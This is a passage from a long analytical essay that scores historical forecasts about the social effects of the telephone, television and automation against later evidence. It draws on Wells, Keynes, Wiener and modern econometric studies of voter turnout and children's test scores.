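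Cities became both denser and more spread out, and one firm could contribute to both changes. Pounds described the president of a car company who sat in an office on Broadway and talked to factory managers in Michigan as easily as to a secretary in the next room. Once managers could run distant plants by telephone, the factories could move to cheaper land while the managers gathered in Manhattan towers. Writers who had forecast either denser or looser cities could therefore point to New York in 1940 as evidence that they had the direction of change right.

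The test of stated cause is the hardest to apply. To know what the telephone did to American cities, a historian would have to know how they would have grown with lifts, steel frames, trams and cars but no telephones. Pool was describing this kind of problem when he wrote, in a passage that American Heritage quotes, that "aft-casts" are "almost as hard as forecasts". Carty's argument about lifts was an aft-cast, since the skyscrapers he was explaining already stood. Forecasts that the telephone would make tall offices possible, or make cities spread out, cannot be judged right or wrong.

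Pool was also realistic about what a good forecaster can achieve. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls an essay in which Pool imagined three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Pool would predict the third, but he would also predict that he was wrong, because there was a 0.6 chance of one of the other two. By that reasoning, a forecaster who is right 40% of the time may have chosen as well as anyone could, so the modest percentages in the studies of Wise and Albright do not by themselves prove poor judgement.

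### Concerts by wire

Many people in the nineteenth century expected the telephone to be used for broadcasting. At the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876, Bell impressed the judges by transmitting Hamlet's soliloquy, not a conversation. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people "in slippers and dressing gown" choosing among the day's public entertainments in every city on Earth.

For a while this forecast looked sound. In 1893 Theodore Puskas opened a telephone newspaper in Hungary that eventually had more than six thousand subscribers. They could hear news, stock prices and reports from Parliament during the day, and theatre, concerts and lectures in the evening. Some could attach a phonograph that started at the first sound on the line and recorded the news for later.

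Radio made the service obsolete nearly everywhere. Bellamy's forecast was partly right, because people did come to receive entertainment at home from a distance, though not by telephone. A historian who checked only whether the telephone became a broadcasting medium would mark the forecast wrong and miss how well Bellamy had understood the demand.

### What Claude Fischer found about telephone users

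The sociologist Claude Fischer later studied how customers used telephones, and his findings complicate Pool's good opinion of the builders. According to Fischer (1990), the industry saw the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would use it for practical messages. Customers used it to chat. In 1909 one telephone manager surveyed calls and was displeased to find that 30% were "idle gossip" lasting an average of 7.5 minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

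The companies were slow to accept this. Reed (2000), reviewing Fischer's history *America Calling*, says that their advertising moved from practical uses to social ones only in the 1920s, after managers realised that more Americans were buying cars than telephones. The builders had foreseen the network decades ahead but misjudged a large part of what people would do with it, even though they had customers' calls to learn from.

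Fischer's evidence also bears on critics' fear that calls would replace visits between friends, and on promoters' claim that the telephone would free people from their localities and connect them with strangers far away. *Technology developement & Community* quotes an observer of 1891 who thought the telephone offered "neighborship without propinquity", meaning neighbours who did not live nearby.

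Fischer combined national statistics on who had telephones with histories of three towns near San Francisco (Antioch, Palo Alto and San Rafael), and his team interviewed 35 elderly residents. The blog post *Claude Fischer's America Calling* (2013) summarises his findings. Americans, especially women, used the telephone to arrange more gatherings, and so saw more of one another in person. They mostly called people they already knew, which strengthened local ties. What the critics feared did not happen, and the promoters predicted change in the wrong direction.

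These findings support the hope of less loneliness on farms only indirectly, because none of the three places was a farming district in the Midwest. Three Californian towns also cannot represent the whole country, and Reed questioned Fischer's selective use of some documents. The findings fit poorly with Pounds's view that quick communication was reducing regional differences and making Americans' tastes more alike.

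Fischer concluded that the telephone had not changed American culture in any significant way, while the blogger thought it obviously had. They disagree partly about the meaning of "significant", since both accept that people socialised more. If Fischer is right about the size of the change, the writers who said little about the telephone's social effects may have missed less than Pool feared.

### Wells's city of one hour each way

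Wells had an unusually explicit method for forecasting the effects of transport. London's population had multiplied by seven in a hundred years, and like many people he had once assumed that this growth would continue. He had pictured another century of it, with people packed into gigantic tenements. In *Anticipations* he abandoned this projection and asked what had limited the size of cities.

Wells reasoned that people would probably never spend more than two hours a day travelling to and from work, so a city could extend only as far from its centre as a person could travel in an hour. If *v* is the speed in miles per hour, the radius is *v* miles and the area is π*v*² square miles, so doubling the speed quadruples the available land. The table gives the radii that Wells used, with areas rounded.

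| Transport | Radius in miles | Area in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 4 | 50 |
| Horse-drawn vehicles | 8 | 200 |
| Suburban travel at 30 mph | 30 | 2,800 |
| Fast travel by 2000 | 100 | 31,000 |

Railways at first made cities more crowded. Long-distance lines brought trade and people to the centre, and most workers still had to live within walking distance of their jobs. Wells thought that cheap, fast local travel would reverse this. A city of 40 million spread over 31,000 square miles would have about 1,300 people per square mile, compared with 80,000 in a walking city of four million.

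Faster travel would only make the spread possible, so Wells also asked who would want to move. He thought prosperous families would move out for gardens, country air, their children's health and a separate house. Shops, schools and doctors kept them near the centre, but he expected better deliveries to reduce the need to live near shops, and new local centres to reduce the need to live near the city's schools and doctors. People would still enjoy crowds and theatres, and city centres would become places to shop and meet. Workers and tradespeople would follow the prosperous families outwards.

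Writing when cars were still rare, he also expected lorries, private cars and motor buses to compete with the railways, which would keep heavy goods such as coal and timber. He thought bus companies would build roads reserved for vehicles with soft tyres. The roads he described were much like motorways in that they were wide, kept opposing traffic apart and had bridges instead of level crossings.

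Wells expected motorways too early, however. He imagined an Englishman reading in 1910 that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of them. Italy opened its first long motorway in 1924, Germany built its network in the 1930s, and Britain had no motorway until 1958. Governments, rather than bus companies, built most of them.

Wells's main forecast was that faster travel would spread the city. Cities did spread, and Baum-Snow's study of American highways partly supports the cause he gave. But he overestimated how large they would grow. He thought London, Berlin and St Petersburg would go well beyond 20 million people and New York would probably reach 40 million. The Wilson Quarterly put the New York area at 19 million in 2007. He also overestimated speed, as few commuters ever averaged 100 miles an hour from door to door. Though only partly right, the forecast is more impressive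 than that sounds, because Wells identified a mechanism and predicted the opposite of what simple projection had suggested.

He overestimated the telephone's effect on office work. He wrote that a businessman could bargain and threaten from his library at home, so the expensive city office and the daily journey would steadily become less necessary. Most office workers were still travelling to work at the end of the century. His reasoning was similar to the rest of his argument, but he assumed that a call could do almost everything a meeting could, which his own description of people who loved a crowd might have made him doubt.

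Wells also expected moving pavements to replace much city transport. He worked out that seven parallel platforms, each four miles an hour faster than the last, would fit into a 24-foot tunnel and carry passengers at 28 miles an hour. In a footnote, he doubted that flying would ever seriously change transport.

### Crabtree's 80%

Paul Crabtree's 80% figure for *Anticipations* includes every prediction that was at least partly right. He called about 60% "extremely accurate", which is more surprising, given the forecasts above. Wells wrote in continuous prose and often phrased predictions as proposals or suppositions, so Crabtree had to decide where one forecast ended and the next began. He also thought that missing a city's population by a half or a third was not bad over a hundred years, but that error fails the test of size used here.

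Wells's book also contained good social forecasts beyond transport, including a decline in marriage and more childless couples, and bad ones, such as the end of representative democracy. The Wilson Quarterly notes that it apparently never occurred to Wells that women might go out to work in nearly the same numbers as men. In his suburbs, the mistress of the house stayed at home and ordered from the shops by telephone. Crabtree's percentages exclude this omission, but anyone planning a city from the book would have misjudged the daily journeys of half its adults.

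### Clean, quiet and empty streets

Early admirers of the car hoped it would rid the streets of horse dung and the clatter of hooves. A motor cab also took up less road than a horse-drawn one. Wells shared some of this optimism. He complained of the "exasperating trail of stench" behind the motors of his day, but assumed that engineers would very soon produce a fairly quiet engine that did not smell.

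The forecast of cleaner streets was partly right. In Wells's London, mud and manure could ruin a woman's clothes in a single crossing. The dirt that people complained about in 1900 did disappear, but exhaust fumes replaced it. By the 1940s Los Angeles had smog, much of which scientists later traced to cars. It is impossible to tell whether streets became quieter without comparable noise measurements for iron-rimmed wheels and motor traffic.

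The forecast that cars would reduce congestion was wrong. It assumed that the number of vehicles would stay constant, as if each carriage owner would replace one carriage with one car. But people who had never kept a carriage also took up driving, and the number of cars soared.

Wells argued that widening London's streets would not cure congestion, because "every new artery means a series of new whirlpools of traffic" where it met the others. He hoped that the authorities would restrict vans to certain routes and hours, and that moving platforms would replace the buses. He did not, however, expect private cars to fill the centre of the city.

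These are the verdicts on the main forecasts, with the test or problem that decided each one.

| Forecast | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones would defeat crime | Wrong | Size |
| Telephones would make farms less lonely | Partly right | Cars shared the credit |
| Telephones would make tall offices possible | Undecidable | Cause |
| Telephones would spread cities | Undecidable | Cause |
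| Telephones would bring entertainment into homes | Partly right | Radio did it |
| Telephone calls would replace visits | Wrong (false alarm) | Direction |
| Telephones would make the daily journey to work unnecessary | Wrong | Size |
| Faster road travel would spread cities | Partly right | Size |
| Cars would make streets cleaner | Partly right | Exhaust replaced manure |
| Cars would make streets quieter | Undecidable | No comparable measurements |
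| Cars would make streets less congested | Wrong | Direction |

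## Television

Television's effects are easier to judge than the telephone's because American towns got their first stations in different years, partly as a result of World War II and a pause in licensing. Economists later used these differences in timing to estimate how television affected voting and children's test scores.

### A pamphlet for soldiers

In August 1945 the US War Department issued the American Historical Association's *What Is the Future of Television?*, a discussion guide for soldiers. Robert Farr, a staff writer at Science Service, an organisation that popularised science, wrote it. Americans had bought only about 7,000 television sets before the war, paying $175 to $600 for a blurry, greenish picture about ten inches across. Nine stations were broadcasting regular programmes.

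The pamphlet's boldest forecast came from an unnamed former member of the Federal Radio Commission, an early regulator of American broadcasting. He expected that once television sets were as common as radios, families would gather round the screen in the living room, leave the car idle, and give up films, best-selling novels and long telephone calls.

He was wrong about the car, since the number of registered cars in the United States more than doubled between 1945 and 1960. Cinemas did lose about half their audience over roughly the same years, though the decline began before most families had a set. Families also gathered round the screen, at least at first. By 1995 the average household owned 2.3 sets, and audiences were splitting among many channels, as the engineer Paul Baran had warned in 1969 (see the section on the internet).

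Farr was more cautious and more accurate. He suspected that the "utopia by the fireside" some people expected was "a lot of hot air". He thought that advertisers would probably pay for television and that it would entertain people more than it educated them. His evidence came from radio, where a 1942 survey had found that over 70% of night-time programmes were not educational, and listeners preferred Charlie McCarthy, a ventriloquist's dummy, to the professors of the *University of Chicago Round Table*. Farr saw no reason to think that adding pictures would change their preferences.

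He was right on both forecasts. They were about what stations would broadcast and who would pay, rather than about side effects, but the later research suggests that television's side effects depended heavily on the programmes.

### Sarnoff, de Forest and the televised professor

David Sarnoff was president of the Radio Corporation of America, which made sets and owned the NBC network. In an essay for the American Television Society's *The 1946 American Television Directory* (1946), he predicted that television sets would replace all of America's 50 million radios and that rich and poor alike would see the wider world through them. Almost every home did get a set, but people kept their radios. Elon University's *1920s*, a timeline of the medium, lists about 8,000 American households with television in 1946 and 45.7 million in 1960. Like Bell with the telephone, Sarnoff was describing a product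 his company intended to sell.

The radio pioneer Lee de Forest dismissed television in 1926 as a commercial impossibility, but by 1947 he expected it to help create "a more mature population". He predicted that people would live in private homes, away from crowded city apartments, and use their leisure more wisely. Hall quotes this passage in the lecture *The dream world of television* and calls it a better guide to de Forest's wishes than to the future. Americans did move to the suburbs, but highways explain a good part of that, and there is no agreed way to measure a population's maturity.

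Other enthusiasts expected television to bring peace. Thomas Hutchinson wrote in 1946 that it should do more than any other "material force" to bring understanding on earth, and an advertisement in the directory that carried Sarnoff's essay made a similar promise. Such forecasts cannot be judged right or wrong, because even a historian who could measure understanding between nations would struggle to separate television's effect from those of trade, travel and the Cold War.

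Some insiders expected the public to lose interest in television. A *New York Times* reporter wrote in 1939 that the average American family had no time to sit and watch a screen, and in 1946 the film producer Darryl Zanuck said that people would soon tire of staring at a plywood box. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006) reports that by 1950 households with a set were watching more than four and a half hours a day. People repeat these two remarks because they are embarrassing, which makes them poor evidence of how common such doubts were.

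Plans to teach by television date back to at least 1933, when the University of Iowa announced a series of illustrated lectures, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Predictions for Educational TV in the 1930s*. The few people with receivers had mostly built them at home, and they needed a radio to hear the sound. In 1935 the magazine *Short Wave Craft* forecast that lectures "of every conceivable kind" would reach people at home, and that practical television was possibly a year or two away. It predicted that geometry would suit television especially well, because a radio lecturer cannot draw a diagram.

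There was already reason to doubt that television would bring lectures into the home. Many universities had opened radio stations in the 1920s and lost their listeners, partly because good lecturers were often dull on the air. In 1952 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed stations, set aside 242 noncommercial channels to encourage educational television. Within a year it was clear that there was not enough money to make the programmes. Like Bellamy's vision of concerts by telephone, the forecast was partly right, since lectures at home did eventually become common, but mainly over the internet.

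### What people feared by 1956

*The Age of Television* (Bogart, 1956) gives an estimate that half of all Americans watched Mary Martin play Peter Pan on 7 March 1955. The book brought together every study Leo Bogart could find on television's effects on American life. Bogart worked at the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, which had an obvious interest in the subject, but he tried to keep to the evidence. He wrote that even the selling power Sarnoff had promised advertisers was difficult to measure.

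Some of the last people to buy a television told researchers they were afraid it would "take over" their lives. The public worried most about children, and psychiatrists and child psychologists were arguing over whether the programmes disturbed them. Bogart thought there was "more opinion than evidence on this point". He believed television had changed how Americans spent their time but not what they valued, and he called it a catalyst that sped up changes already under way.

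The psychiatrist Eugene Glynn was more alarmed. In a 1956 work that Hall quotes, he described adults with depression or schizophrenia who seemed to use television to satisfy a longing to be infants again. He expected children who grew up with television to develop the same traits. A few patients are weak evidence for a forecast about a whole generation. None of the later studies discussed here measured such traits, so the forecast that television would make people passive remains undecidable.

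Bogart's figures came mostly from interviews, and many of them compared families who owned a set with families who did not. But the two groups differed in other ways. One of his tables is headed "Heavy Interest in Television Reflects Heavy Interest in All Media". An early buyer might therefore read more magazines than a neighbour without a set, even if television had cut the buyer's reading.

Two surveys of children dealt with this problem better. *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) describes both. The first, Eleanor Maccoby's survey of 622 children in Boston in 1950 and 1951, matched those with and without television by age, sex and social class. Children with television read less, did less homework, spent over an hour less in active play and went to bed almost half an hour later.

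The second survey, in 1959, compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which could receive television. First-grade children there watched for about 100 minutes a day. Compared with children in the other town, they spent:

- 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio
- 33 fewer minutes playing
- 20 fewer minutes reading and watching films
- 13 fewer minutes sleeping

These add up to 101 minutes, so viewing seems to have replaced other activities almost minute for minute. The fear that television would take time from books and play was well founded. But neither survey could show whether children who read less became worse readers.

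### How late stations became an experiment

The FCC licensed commercial television in July 1941. Less than a year later the government banned the building of new stations to save materials for the war. The FCC licensed more than 100 stations between 1946 and 1948. In September 1948 it stopped issuing licences because neighbouring stations were interfering with one another, and it resumed in April 1952. A town that just missed the 1948 deadline could wait years longer for television than a similar town that met it.

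Economists use such gaps in a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose turnout falls by three percentage points in counties that have just received television and by one point in similar counties that are still waiting. The estimated effect of television is the difference between the two changes, a two-point drop in turnout. The subtraction removes national trends that affect both groups equally, as well as lasting differences between the groups, such as consistently higher turnout in one of them.

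The weakness is that stations opened first in large, rich cities. If city people had started to vote less for some other reason, the decline would look like an effect of television. Gentzkow dealt with this by using the signal's reach of roughly 100 miles. Chicago's stations served Cook County, with about 4,700 people per square mile, but also Newton County, Indiana, which had 27 people per square mile and no urban population. He could compare rural counties like Newton with equally rural ones that were farther from a big city and got television later.

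This method can settle old forecasts that before-and-after comparisons leave open, because it tests a forecast's direction and stated cause together. But if television changed how presidential candidates campaigned, voters in counties without a station would have noticed too, and the comparison would miss the effect. The method also needs an outcome that somebody recorded in every place, such as votes or test scores, so it cannot test de Forest's forecast of a mature population.

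### Voters who stopped reading about Congress

Broadcasters and other observers had promised that television would be good for democracy. Sig Mickelson of CBS wrote in 1960 of an "infinite broadening of the democratic process" that would help all Americans understand the issues, and his colleague Frank Stanton expected a more direct link between Washington and the people. These forecasts came late, since most homes already had a set by then, but writers had made similar ones since at least 1951.

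Gentzkow tested the promise by measuring television's effect on turnout in congressional elections in about 3,000 counties. In off-year elections, which fall midway between presidential ones, each year of television lowered turnout by about 0.2 percentage points, or about two points a decade. In presidential years the estimate was 0.07 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero.

He then calculated that by 1970, television had lowered turnout outside the South by 5.6 points in off-year elections and 3.1 points in presidential years. Between the 1950s and the last two decades of the century, turnout fell by 11 points in off-year elections and 13 points in presidential years. Television therefore accounts for about half of the off-year fall and possibly a quarter of the presidential one.

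Television's share of the fall is much less certain than the direction of its effect. In two other versions of the calculation, the off-year loss was 4.1 or 9.5 points, which would be 37% or 86% of the fall. Gentzkow advised great caution about the size of the effect.

His explanation is that people swapped newspapers and radio, which covered politics fairly thoroughly, for television, which was mostly entertainment. Radio listening fell from four hours a day per household in 1950 to just over two in 1955. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted only 15 minutes. A local station also had little time for any one congressional race, since its signal might cover many districts.

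A national survey from the 1952 election supports this. In counties with television, people were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have followed it on the radio. Among people who planned to vote in a House of Representatives race, those in television counties were 25 points less likely to be able to name a candidate. The survey covered a single year, so it is weaker evidence than the turnout figures. The effect on off-year turnout was larger where a television market contained more congressional districts, which also fits the explanation.

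If television crowded out local news, people in markets with many districts should also have known less about their candidates, but the survey showed no sign of this.

The hopeful forecast got the direction of change wrong for the United States. More people could see their politicians, but fewer voted, and fewer knew who was running in local races.

### Test scores in 1965

Parents had worried that broadcasting would harm children's minds since it began, and many people later blamed television for the fall in verbal SAT scores during the 1970s. Many studies found that children who watched more television did worse at school. But heavy viewers also tended to come from families whose children did worse at school for other reasons.

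In a 2008 article, Gentzkow and Shapiro used the scores of more than 300,000 American pupils, aged about 11, 14 and 17, who were tested in 1965 for a government study known as the Coleman Report. Where television arrived in 1954, the oldest pupils had spent their preschool years without it, while the youngest had had it all their lives. The economists compared the scores of different age groups within each area and checked whether the gap between them varied with the date the first station opened.

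Each extra year of television before school raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, or less than a third of a point on an IQ-style scale with a standard deviation of 15. The result was also compatible with no effect or a little harm, but the economists could rule out a loss greater than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. Over five preschool years, that maximum loss would be 0.15 standard deviations, or a little over two points on the same scale. They also found no evidence of harm to homework, years of schooling or later earnings, though those estimates were less precise.

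These figures measure whether a child's area had television, not how long the child watched. That would matter more if few families had owned sets, but sets spread fast. Between 1949 and 1955 ownership rose from 4% to 66% among people who had not finished high school, and from 8% to 82% among those who had. (This also bears out Sarnoff's forecast about rich and poor.)

Reading scores went up slightly, even though the surveys had found that children with television spent less time reading. The gains on verbal, reading and general knowledge tests were largest for children from homes where English was not the main language, children whose mothers had not finished high school, and non-white children. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that the effect of television depends on what a child would have been doing instead. A child who heard little English at home may have learned a fair amount of it from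 three hours of *I Love Lucy* and *Howdy Doody*.

The fear that television would seriously damage American children's schooling was a false alarm, at least for the first generation to grow up with it.

### Different programmes, different effects

A forecaster might conclude that television is bad for turnout and harmless to children. Research in other countries contradicts both halves.

A public broadcaster introduced television to Norway in the 1960s and 1970s, and mountains and fjords largely determined which municipalities could receive it first. Sørensen (2016), in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, followed turnout over four decades and found that it rose modestly where television arrived. Viewers quickly came to rely on television for political news and became more interested in politics. Mickelson's forecast was roughly right for Norway, although he did not make it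 about that country.

Public ownership alone does not explain the difference. When Canada introduced television in 1952, the government allowed only one station in each area, either public or private, to spread the service across the country as quickly as possible. *From Couch to Poll* (Bühler and Dickens, 2024) uses this rule to compare public and private television within one country, and finds that turnout fell only in districts with a public station.

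Private and public stations showed similar amounts of entertainment, and newspaper circulation fell at a similar rate in districts with either kind. But in prime time, private stations broadcast 40 minutes of locally made news and information for every hour made nationally, compared with 18 minutes on public stations, because local news was cheap to make and helped to pay for imported American shows. Members of Parliament from districts with private stations also mentioned places in their own districts more often and voted against their parties more.

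Engineers did not put up transmitters at random, so Bühler and Dickens used a computer to shuffle the opening dates 500 times and work out the signal strength to expect in each district. They then looked at districts where the real signal was stronger or weaker than expected.

Different voting systems may explain why national public television lowered turnout in Canada but raised it in Norway. Canadians elect a single local member, so national news gives them limited help in choosing, whereas Norwegians vote for party lists. Neither study tests this explanation, and the two countries differed in many other ways.

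The findings on children vary as well. In *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019) studied the later spread of cable television across Norway, which brought commercial channels. Boys with more exposure to these channels had lower cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school. The researchers found no effect on high-school completion among girls. They think light entertainment replaced more demanding activities for the boys, and the harm appeared to be greatest in educated families. That fits the American results better than it first seems to, since boys with many books at home had more stimulating alternatives to television.

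Mediaset, Silvio Berlusconi's commercial television network, reached about half of Italians by 1985 and nearly all of them by 1990, but it broadcast no news until 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compared towns where hills blocked the signal with neighbouring towns that received it. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did about one percentage point better in towns that had received the network before 1985.

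Italian towns that received Silvio Berlusconi's television channels, with their soap operas and quiz shows, a few years before other towns were still voting differently more than two decades later. They gave his party more support in five elections. The effect was close to ten percentage points among people who first received the channels before the age of ten or after 55. Durante and colleagues explain the two groups differently. Those exposed as children grew up with weaker literacy and numeracy, were less interested in politics and were less likely to belong to voluntary associations. The older viewers became loyal to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi. In 2013 his party's advantage disappeared, and the same towns voted more heavily for the Five Star Movement, a new populist party led by a former comedian.

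Whether television's effect was positive or negative thus depended on what stations broadcast and what the programmes replaced. The Canadian study is the strongest evidence for this because it alone compares different content within the same medium, country and period. The other comparisons are between different countries and decades.

Early forecasts about television left out the decisions that mattered most, because nobody had made them yet. Farr correctly guessed that American stations would mostly entertain, but he could not have known in 1945 that Canada would allow one station per area, or that an Italian government would rescue Mediaset by decree after prosecutors had moved to shut down its transmitters.

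### Two effects missing from the forecasts

Nobody in this sample predicted that television would reduce voting by drawing people away from local political news. The former radio commissioner listed films, novels, detective stories and telephone calls among the things families would give up, but he did not mention newspapers.

The second unforeseen effect occurred in Italy, where entertainment television without any political content made viewers more likely to support populist parties years later. The idea that a television star could sway voters was familiar by 1957, when Elia Kazan's film *A Face in the Crowd* told such a story, but Kazan's character spoke to his audience directly. The idea that cartoons and soap operas could shape how children would vote as adults is much stranger.

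The verdicts below apply to the United States, which is the country these forecasters were writing about.

| Forecast | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Families would have no time for television | Wrong | Direction |
| Families would leave the car idle | Wrong | Direction |
| Families would gather round one screen | Partly right | They later bought more sets |
| Families would give up films, novels and long telephone calls | Partly right | Cinemas lost audiences; little evidence on the rest |
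| Television would entertain more than educate | Right | Radio was a good guide |
| Lectures at home would become commonplace | Partly right | The internet did most of it |
| Television would bring peace and wiser living | Undecidable | No agreed measure |
| Television would inform voters and involve them in politics | Wrong | Direction |
| Television would take children's time from reading and play | Right | Direction; no size stated |
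| Television would seriously harm children's schooling | Wrong (false alarm) | Size |
| Television would make people passive | Undecidable | No measure of the trait |

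## Automation, jobs and leisure

Forecasts about work are easier to score than most, because governments have counted jobs, hours and wages for most of a century and forecasters often gave numbers. Between 1930 and 1966, some writers expected machines to give people more free time than they could use, some expected machines to leave people without wages, and several expected both.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

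At the start of the Great Depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher by 2030. He relied on compound growth, which needs to average only 1.4% a year to produce a fourfold rise in a century and 2.1% to produce an eightfold rise. He also warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he called it a temporary phase.

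Later in the essay, Keynes presented the famous fifteen-hour week partly as a way to accommodate people's habit of working. He thought people would eventually satisfy their basic needs and prefer to spend their energy on other things, but the habit was so strong that everyone would still want some work. Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week could share out the work that remained. He worried more that people would not know what to do with their freedom.

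He assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War followed, and the world's population has since roughly quadrupled. Incomes rose anyway, so the failure of these assumptions does not explain why his forecast about hours was wrong.

Friedman (2015) checked both of Keynes's predictions against US data in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*. Output per person was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level. The full-time working week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. At that pace it would have reached 25 hours by 2030, so Keynes expected the decline to speed up. It continued at nearly the old pace until 1970, when the average was just under 39 hours, and then stopped. The average was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

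Americans therefore got about a quarter of the reduction Keynes predicted. His forecast was partly right by the tests used here, because the direction was correct and a drop of eight hours a week is large, though people usually treat it as a plain failure.

Friedman blames rising inequality for the halt in the decline of working hours. Median family income, adjusted for inflation, grew by 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 but by only 0.3% a year from then until 2012. The average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers, in 2013 dollars, fell from $21.23 in 1973 to $20.13 in 2013. Most families' incomes had not grown enough for them to take the extra leisure Keynes predicted. At the average rate for 1947 to 2012, median income would rise to about three and a half times its starting level in a century, a little below the bottom of Keynes's predicted range.

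Friedman also considered whether people kept working because jobs had become more pleasant. Nearly half of American workers were farmers or farm labourers in 1870, and barely 1% are today. But the move from fields to offices was well under way before 1970, so it cannot easily explain why hours stopped falling then. His own explanation fits the timing better, though it does not show why highly paid people, who could afford to work less, often work very long hours. Part of the answer may be the desire to feel superior to other people, which Keynes wrote might be insatiable.

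Americans did gain a lot of leisure in retirement. According to a 2020 retrospective in The American Interest, a man who retired at 65 in 1960 could expect to live 13 more years. By 2020 most men had stopped working by 65, and at that age they could expect to live 18 more. Few of the writers who worried about leisure discussed retirement. The sociologist David Riesman proposed a federal Office of Recreation to help people cope with their free time, and Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected the lower middle class of 2000 to work two-thirds as many hours as in 1965.

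### Norbert Wiener's automatic factory

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had studied self-correcting machines during the Second World War, published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950 (Language Log's *AI panics* reprints long extracts). He argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle, but a computer connected to sensors could also replace routine judgement, in offices as well as factories. He called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour. Anyone competing with it, he wrote, would have to accept a slave's economic conditions, and the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He estimated that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established, which meant between 1960 and 1970.

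The predicted mass unemployment did not happen. Unemployment in the United States had reached about 25% in 1933. Between 1947 and 1969, its highest annual average was 6.8%, in 1958, and by 1969 it had fallen to 3.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024).

Wiener was nearly right about when the first machines would appear. In 1961, General Motors began using an industrial robot to lift red-hot door handles from a production line. But labour was plentiful, the robots were expensive and unproven, and few American manufacturers bought them. The linguist Mark Liberman thinks Wiener badly underestimated how hard it would be to make machines recognise patterns and control complicated movements.

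Wiener's forecast was a false alarm, though it could be defended as conditional. The retrospective *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* describes him as expecting a depression unless somebody took countermeasures, and Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that he thought a crisis very likely if there was a third world war. In such a war, the army would take the men, factories would replace them with machines, and the machines would still be doing the work afterwards. There was no such war. But in the book Wiener wrote that the unemployment was "perfectly clear", and there is no good evidence that anyone averted it by acting on his advice.

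### The "Triple Revolution" memorandum

In March 1964 a group of mostly American writers, activists and academics, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about changes in weapons, human rights and production. The group, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), was most concerned with production. It thought the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, which it called "cybernation", would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour.

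The committee thought the problem was that most people's right to consume depended on having a job. It expected that workers who lost their jobs to machines would buy less, which would put others out of work and leave factories idle while people lived in poverty. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income.

It supported this argument with recent figures. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. The committee credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It also argued that official statistics missed people who had given up looking for work, and estimated that more than eight million people wanted jobs, twice the official count.

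Several of its forecasts are specific enough to score:

- **Productivity would grow faster "from now on".** Growth slowed instead, and since the 1960s it has generally been 2% a year or less.
- **Private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.** They added about 13 million between 1964 and 1975.
- **Black unemployment would not fall substantially.** The rate for non-white workers fell from nearly 10% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969, though it remained about twice the white rate.
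- **More and more people would leave the labour force.** Overall participation rose because women took paid jobs, but men's participation did fall.

The committee mistook a few years of slow demand for a permanent change. Congress had passed a large tax cut a month before the committee sent its memorandum, and unemployment soon fell.

### The 1966 Commission's reply

President Johnson signed a law creating a commission on automation in August 1964, when unemployment was about 5%. Unemployment was 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014). The fourteen members included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, IBM's Thomas Watson and the economist Robert Solow. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that Johnson's government had appointed them to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that only two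 were economists.

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress described the belief that machines would soon make paid work obsolete and answered, "We dissent from this view." The commission accepted that technology put particular people out of work in particular places, but argued that total unemployment depended mainly on whether spending grew fast enough.

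The argument rests on simple arithmetic. If each worker produces more and the number of workers also grows, the economy has to sell more to keep the same share of people employed. Shorter hours reduce the amount of growth needed:

required growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − yearly fall in hours

The commission expected output per hour to rise by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%. Working hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4% a year. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year to stop unemployment from rising, a rate the American economy had seldom sustained. The commission did not expect the economy to grow that fast without government help.

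The commission also had evidence against the idea that machines had made less educated workers unemployable. As spending rose in 1965, unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front and reach the people at the back when they need more workers.

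At the commission's request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that 88.7 million people would be employed in 1975. The actual number was about 86 million. The projection was close partly because two errors offset each other. Unemployment was 8.5%, not the 3% the Bureau had assumed, but the labor force was larger than it had expected.

An oil shock and the effort to control inflation explain the high unemployment of 1975 better than the automation pessimists' theory does. If machines had been displacing workers faster than the economy could absorb them, output per hour should have been rising quickly, but productivity growth had slowed by then. The oil shock and the fight against inflation also show that the commission was too confident about policy. Daniel Bell, one of its members, had declared that full employment was "no problem" for a peacetime government willing to tax and spend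 as needed.

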